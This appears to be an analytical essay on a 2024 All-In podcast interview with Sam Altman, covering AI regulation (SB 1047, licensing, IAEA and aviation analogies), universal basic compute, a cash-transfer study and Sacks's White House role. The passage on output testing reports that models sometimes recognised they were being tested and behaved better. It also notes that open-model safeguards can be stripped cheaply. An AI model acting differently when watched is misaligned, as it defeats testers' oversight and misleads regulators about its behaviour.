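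Friedberg's claim about Washington was better supported. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 only required developers of the most powerful models to notify the government and share their safety-test results. But in April 2024 Senator Mitt Romney and three colleagues published a framework under which developers of frontier models would need a licence before release. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had proposed a licensing body with power to audit companies in 2023. Neither outline was yet a bill, but both included the government approval that Friedberg described.

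The hosts could also have made a better case against SB 1047. Two days before the episode, SIIA (2024), a software trade association, and nine other business groups sent the Appropriations Committee a letter opposing the bill. They pointed out that it also covered any model that performed about as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. As methods improved, it would cover cheaper models and eventually those of the start-ups Calacanis was worried about. A developer would also have to rule out capabilities that appeared only after outside experts had modified its model, with a "reasonable margin for safety" that nobody had defined. The state would hold sensitive company documents. Fines could reach 10 per cent of a model's development cost for a first violation and 30 per cent after that, and a court could order the model's deletion, though only in response to harm or an imminent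 threat to public safety.

A company facing those penalties might hold back a useful model even if no official told it to. Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, conceded in his *Q and A* that it might eventually put a practical limit on how capable an open-weight model could be, and that legislators or regulators might later extend the requirements unwisely.

The legislature dealt with some of this. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) explains that adding the $100 million cost threshold kept the bill from reaching smaller companies as computing got cheaper. But the legislature moved the other way on audits. A June analysis by the California Assembly proposed third-party audits from 2028, and the final bill required them every year. The auditors would have checked whether a developer was following its own safety protocol.

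Friedberg and Altman's prediction that any such rules would make no sense in 12 months was too strong. In September 2025 California enacted a milder law, SB 53, which makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. It uses the same threshold as SB 1047, 10^26 operations. SB 1047 also allowed for the rules to change, since the Frontier Model Division would have issued guidance on the thresholds and updated it at least every two years. That is close to the agency-based approach Altman said he preferred.

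### Could a guard model do the job?

Palihapitiya suggested Meta's approach as an alternative and asked whether it was the right solution. Meta let its Llama models develop "as unfettered as possible" and offered a separate model, Llama Guard, to check what users ask and what Llama answers. Altman didn't discuss Llama Guard. He said that some things would go wrong with current models, but that he had no catastrophic worries about a model at GPT-4's level and saw many safe ways to release one.

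A guard model is useful to a business that runs Llama for its own customers, because the business controls what passes between the model and the customers. Mowshowitz objected that a guard works only if it always stands between the user and the model, and is capable enough to understand what the model is doing. Anyone who downloads open weights can leave the guard out. The refusals trained into the model are little help, since Brookings reports that people can strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. These weaknesses would matter a great deal for the models Altman wanted his agency to test, though they mattered less in May 2024 if he was right about GPT-4.

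### Nuclear inspectors and aircraft

Altman's two comparisons suggest a more intrusive agency than the one he described. The IAEA's inspectors mainly check that countries without nuclear weapons aren't diverting nuclear material to make bombs, and the agency doesn't oversee the weapons of countries that have them. Inspectors compare a plant's records with what is there, measure the material, and use seals and cameras to see whether anyone has moved it. Governments must also give the agency design information for each plant, and the standard agreement obliges it to protect commercial secrets. Inspectors have therefore had to deal with concerns like Friedberg's about trade secrets for decades.

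This kind of inspection works because plutonium is scarce and hard to make, and the IAEA treats about eight kilograms as enough for a bomb. The nearest equivalent in AI is the advanced chip. Inspectors could count chips in a data centre, which suits a threshold based on hardware, but they can't count copies of a model's weights once somebody has published or stolen them. The comparison is also weak politically, because the recognised nuclear powers, including the United States and China, accept inspections only at civilian sites they choose to offer. Those two countries have most of the leading AI developers, so an AI agency that inspected them on the same terms would have little to inspect.

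Altman said that safety-testing an aircraft was "different than reading all of your code". But American regulators certify an aircraft's design as well as its performance. The manufacturer submits drawings, specifications and calculations along with its test results. For software whose failure could cause a crash, the accepted standard calls for reviews of the source code and tests that exercise every decision in it. The Federal Aviation Administration leaves much of this work to the manufacturer's staff. Boeing's 737 MAX passed its tests, but the agency's officials did not fully understand a piece of its flight-control software that contributed to two crashes and 346 deaths.

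Altman could have argued more convincingly that an inspector would learn very little from reading a model's weights "one by one" and more from testing what the model does. An engineer can trace a line of aircraft software to the requirement it serves, but nobody can do that for most of a model's weights. Testing also suits OpenAI, which could submit to it without handing over its closed weights.

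But output testing has gaps too. Testers may miss an ability that a determined user later finds, which is why SB 1047 required tests on modified versions of a model. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, reported that models sometimes recognised they were being tested and behaved better as a result. Testers are more likely to notice this if they can examine the model's internal workings and not only its answers.

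### What Altman and OpenAI have asked for since

In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener that the bill would slow innovation and could drive engineers and companies out of California, and that the federal government should make such rules. This was consistent with Altman's comments on the podcast about state laws. Two former OpenAI employees, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, replied that Altman kept calling for regulation but opposed it when it was actually proposed. The same month OpenAI agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test its models before release. Altman welcomed the agreement and said it was important for this testing to happen at the national level.

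Opposing the bill is evidence against the simplest version of the capture theory, that OpenAI wants rules to burden its competitors. But a company would also be expected to oppose the bill if it preferred an agency in the distant future to a law that might bind it the next year.

By May 2025 Altman had moved further from his original position, telling a Senate committee that requiring government approval before developers release powerful AI would be "disastrous" for America's lead. Two years earlier he had asked senators to require licences. His new view is hard to reconcile with the aircraft comparison, because an aircraft that fails certification can't carry passengers. An agency able to stop a release would be giving the approval he had called disastrous, but without that power, a developer could ignore a failed test.

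Altman raised the idea again in February 2026 at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, where he said the world might need something like the IAEA to coordinate on AI and respond quickly as circumstances changed.

No such agency exists. Several governments, including Britain, the United States and Japan, have institutes that test models and compare methods through an international network, but the network has no power over developers. A scientific panel that the United Nations set up in 2025 assesses research and doesn't test models. The European Commission is the closest thing to a cross-border regulator. Under the EU's AI Act, which member governments approved 11 days after the podcast came out, the Commission can evaluate the most capable general-purpose models sold in Europe, restrict them, and ask for access to their source code. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its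 training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in SB 1047.

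## How did the press, critics and the hosts receive the interview?

After Altman left, the hosts discussed the interview without mentioning regulation. Calacanis began with "some breaking news" that the device and chip projects were part of OpenAI. Altman had said only that such companies would belong to OpenAI if it went ahead with them, and that it had nothing finished to announce.

Palihapitiya expected OpenAI to be one of the four companies that matter in AI, but thought it was still unclear where the money would be. He understood Altman to mean that the models would all be about equally good and that customers would pay for what companies built around them. He compared this to Amazon, which charges businesses to run free open-source software for them. But one of the hosts, not Altman, had suggested that the models would be alike, and Altman hadn't agreed.

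Sacks still thought there had been a culture clash on the old board, though he admitted that "we don't really know more than that". He was more interested in Altman's idea of an assistant that could push back and Altman's hopes for AI in biology.

### What the press picked out

Some outlets led with Altman's call for an international agency to monitor AI, which the hosts had skipped. The agency was in the headlines of both DailyAI's *Sam Altman says international agency should monitor AI models* (2024) and Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says the AI revolution should face regulations*. Windows Central also included his comparison with aircraft and said cost would be a major factor in any new AI device because people already pay for phones. Altman had concluded the opposite, that a device would have to be different because a cheaper one wouldn't persuade people to carry a second gadget.

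Slashdot, TechSpot and Business Insider's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income* led with "universal basic compute", an idea Altman had discussed for about half a minute.

### Universal basic compute

A host mentioned people's fears about jobs and asked about a trial of universal basic income Altman had started while running Y Combinator. A universal basic income is a regular cash payment to everyone, with no conditions. Altman said he had become interested in the idea in 2016, when he began to take AI seriously. He disliked most government policies for helping the poor and believed people would make good decisions if they simply had money.

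Altman wondered whether the future might look more like universal basic compute. Everyone would receive part of AI's productive power instead of dollars, as a share of the computing capacity that runs "GPT-7", his name for some future model. They could use their share, resell it or donate it to somebody doing cancer research.

Anyone who sells their slice of computing capacity gets a cash payment that rises and falls with the price of computing. They also have to find a buyer, and the price will fall if most people want to sell. Nor can computing capacity be saved, because an hour when a chip sits idle is lost. Giving people money instead avoids these problems, and they can still spend it on computing if they want.

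If AI takes over a large part of the economy, a fixed percentage of AI capacity could become more valuable as AI does more of the work, while a cash payment would stay the same until a government raised it. The share would also guarantee people the use of AI if it became scarce or expensive. It has to be a percentage because the right to a fixed amount of a model's output would probably lose value quickly. A right to GPT-4 Turbo's output, for example, would have lost value when GPT-4o arrived at half the price.

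Rough arithmetic shows how far off this was in 2024. If OpenAI had given away computing worth its entire revenue of $2 billion a year, every American would have got about $6 worth a year. Paying 260 million American adults $1,000 a month would cost about $3 trillion a year.

Altman didn't say whether "everybody" meant Americans or the whole world, whether the slice would replace existing welfare, or who would pay for the capacity and control it. If OpenAI ran the model, it could change the rules for using or reselling a slice, and people would depend on the company for part of their income. TechSpot doubted that many people would welcome computing in place of monthly cash. It expected the scheme to attract the kind of scrutiny that Worldcoin, Altman's eye-scanning project, had faced over privacy.

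In July 2025 Altman returned to the idea on Theo Von's podcast. He imagined dividing part of the world's AI output equally among all eight billion people, who could sell or pool their shares. This clarified that "everybody" meant the world's whole population, but left open who would pay.

The public could also own part of AI's productivity through shares in AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the government take such stakes, and Sacks called this a "stupidity tax", according to a June 2026 headline on Fortune's *David Sacks* page.

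### What the cash study found

Altman told the hosts that the results of the basic income study would come out very soon. TechSpot wrongly reported that he had promised "positive results". It also described payments of "between $50 and $1,000" a month, but the study paid only those two amounts. A thousand people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois received $1,000 a month for three years, and a comparison group of 2,000 received $50.

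The first results, which the economist Eva Vivalt and her colleagues published in July 2024, were mixed. Compared with the $50 group, the people who got $1,000:

- worked about 1.3 hours a week less, and were two percentage points less likely to be in the labour force
- had about $1,500 a year less income, not counting the payments
- spent about $310 a month more, mainly on food, rent and transport, and gave more help to other people
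- did not find better jobs
- had less stress and better mental health in the first year, but not after that

They received $11,400 a year more than the other group, so even after losing other income they were nearly $10,000 ahead, before counting any fall in a partner's earnings. This supports Altman's modest claim on the podcast that money "might solve some problems", but gives less support to the idea that cash helps people into better work.

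The study also can't show what would happen if AI eliminated many jobs, because the recipients lived in an ordinary economy, knew the money would stop after three years, and could still look for work. The study didn't test computing capacity as a substitute for cash either. The hosts had a segment on the study in their 26 July episode, according to the show's TuneIn listing, *All In with Chamath Jason Sacks Friedberg*.

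### Was there any news in it?

Joseph Carlson, who makes videos about investing, said the episode was full of nothingness. Calacanis replied that it contained three major news stories. Mowshowitz placed himself between the two, finding a lot of repetition and fluff, including an account of the firing that Altman had already given on other podcasts, but also "some substantive hints" about OpenAI's plans.

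Mowshowitz's view is the most convincing. Altman gave useful information about who would own any device or chip company, but his case for an international agency was a year old. The hardware threshold and universal basic compute were newer ideas, though he offered both as loose suggestions.

Mowshowitz was harsher about the hosts. He was starting to like them for their curiosity in the first 45 minutes, but then called their comments on regulation "disgraceful". That criticism was justified as far as SB 1047 was concerned. He was also sceptical of Altman's claim that any detailed rules would be wrong within 12 months. If Altman was right, he thought, governments should first make sure they can see what developers are doing.

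The same week, Politico reported that IBM, Meta, Nvidia, the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and others were spending tens of millions of dollars on a campaign against strict AI safety rules, arguing that such rules would hand America's lead to China. Several of the biggest companies were thus paying to stop regulation, which complicates the hosts' suspicion that big companies want it to keep out small ones. The suspicion could still apply to OpenAI, which had its own reasons for what it supported.

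### GPT-4o and GPT-5

When OpenAI announced GPT-4o on 13 May, several of Altman's remarks looked like a preview of the model. OpenAI offered free access to it, as he had wanted, though with limits on use. The model also had the lower cost and shorter delays he had promised without giving a date.

The hosts had complained about ChatGPT's voice feature, which one compared to a CB radio because of the wait for each reply. Altman agreed that it was clunky and called voice "a hint to whatever the next thing is". The old feature used one model to turn speech into text, a second to write an answer and a third to read it out. OpenAI said this took 5.4 seconds on average with GPT-4. GPT-4o handled sound directly and could answer in about a third of a second, but most paying customers had to wait until September for the new voice feature.

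The hosts discussed the launch on 17 May. All-In Podcast Summary's *All-In E179* (2024), an unofficial summary, lists the model's speed, smoother conversation and better translation among the points they covered. Altman presumably knew during the interview what OpenAI was about to release, so the hints he gave are not evidence of foresight.

In the interview, Altman expressed doubt about the name GPT-5. He preferred a system that kept improving to one that went up in numbered steps, and thought society would adapt more easily to continuous improvement. DailyAI concluded that OpenAI was now less likely to release a model called GPT-5, which Mowshowitz correctly didn't believe. Sacks had mentioned reports of a launch in the summer of 2024, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025. Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* described it as clearly better than OpenAI's earlier models at coding and creative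 writing.

Altman was wrong about the name, but he had a point about sudden changes. When GPT-5 came out, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and users who had grown attached to the older model complained. The company brought it back for paying customers within days.

### The safety team's departure

Sutskever and Jan Leike announced on 14 May that they were leaving OpenAI. They had led its "superalignment" team, which the company set up in July 2023 to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. OpenAI had promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then. It disbanded the team after less than a year and moved the remaining members to other groups, according to Platformer's *OpenAI loses its voice*.

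Leike wrote on 17 May that OpenAI had put "shiny products" ahead of safety and that his team had struggled to get computing power. In The Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI's Safety Team Exodus*, a podcast interview about the resignations, Mowshowitz cited a TechCrunch report that the team had asked for only a fraction of the promised 20 per cent and that OpenAI had repeatedly refused. Altman replied to Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it. Mowshowitz called the reply graceful but concluded that outsiders should now treat OpenAI as an ordinary fast-growing start-up that wasn't taking safety seriously.

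That is a lot to conclude from one team's experience, but OpenAI had made a specific promise and chosen the figure itself. The dispute also exposed a gap in the interview. Altman had talked about how an agency might test dangerous models in the future, but the hosts hadn't asked what OpenAI was spending on safety at the time. They hadn't asked about Sutskever either, although they spent several minutes on Altman's firing, which Sutskever had voted for.

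Vox also reported that week that people leaving OpenAI had to promise never to criticise it or risk losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo, one of the former employees who later criticised OpenAI over SB 1047, had refused to sign, although he expected to lose about 85 per cent of his family's wealth as a result. Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the provision, and OpenAI dropped it. The hosts had asked Altman at length about his not owning shares in OpenAI, but the company's treatment of its employees' shares was the more important question.

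The hosts discussed these stories on 24 May. All-In Podcast Summary's *All-In E180* (2024) lists the exit agreements, the departures and a complaint by the actor Scarlett Johansson. She had declined to provide a voice for ChatGPT and then found that one of its voices, "Sky", sounded very much like her. Altman apologised and said that the voice belonged to another actress. He had discussed a related issue in his interview two weeks before the episode, when he told the hosts that asking a model to imitate a particular artist raised different questions from training it on music.

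### Sacks in the White House

In December 2024 Trump chose Sacks as his AI and crypto "czar", an informal title for a presidential adviser in charge of one subject (Lai and Lowenkron, 2024, *Trump names David Sacks as White House AI and crypto czar*). Sacks appears not to have asked Altman about regulation on the podcast, and there is no sign that the interview influenced what Sacks did in office.

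Trump cancelled Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back as president. In July 2025 the White House published an AI plan, which Sacks helped write, to promote open-weight models, speed up data-centre construction and reduce regulation. Under the plan, a government centre would also work with developers to test frontier models for national-security risks. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and told Sacks to help draft a federal law to override them.

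This partly matched Altman's position, since he had feared that every state would write its own rules. But the administration opposed his main proposal. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the United Nations Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI.

Sacks also used the regulatory capture argument that Calacanis had put to Altman against Anthropic, one of OpenAI's rivals. In October 2025 he accused the company of spreading fear to get rules that would suit it, and blamed it for much of the state legislation. In January 2026 he warned that too much pessimism could make America "lose the AI race" (Bove, 2026, *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*).

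Sacks's job was limited to 130 days of service, which he spread over more than a year. *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that when the job ended in March 2026, he became co-chair, with Kratsios, of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. *White House Announces PCAST Members* (Taylor, 2026) noted that almost all of the council's first 13 members were current or former heads of big technology companies and hardly any were university scientists. *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), by the Revolving Door Project, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in government, accuses Sacks of steering AI policy to the industry's benefit while holding extensive investments in AI.

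David Sacks, one of the podcast's hosts, has kept arguing against regulation. In June he said that America was six to nine months ahead of China and that too many rules could lose it that lead (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). In August he said that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted a "DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for their queues. Jeremy Kahn of Fortune replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Aviation, which Altman used as an example on the podcast, is one of them.

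In September 2026 Sacks said that developers were responsible for making their technology safe and that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". CBS News still called him a top Trump adviser on AI in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Later that month Trump said he would appoint a new AI czar. In *New Trump AI adviser won’t fix industry’s problems*, Gold (2026) saw this as an administration that usually argues the leading developers can police themselves trying to repair the industry's image.
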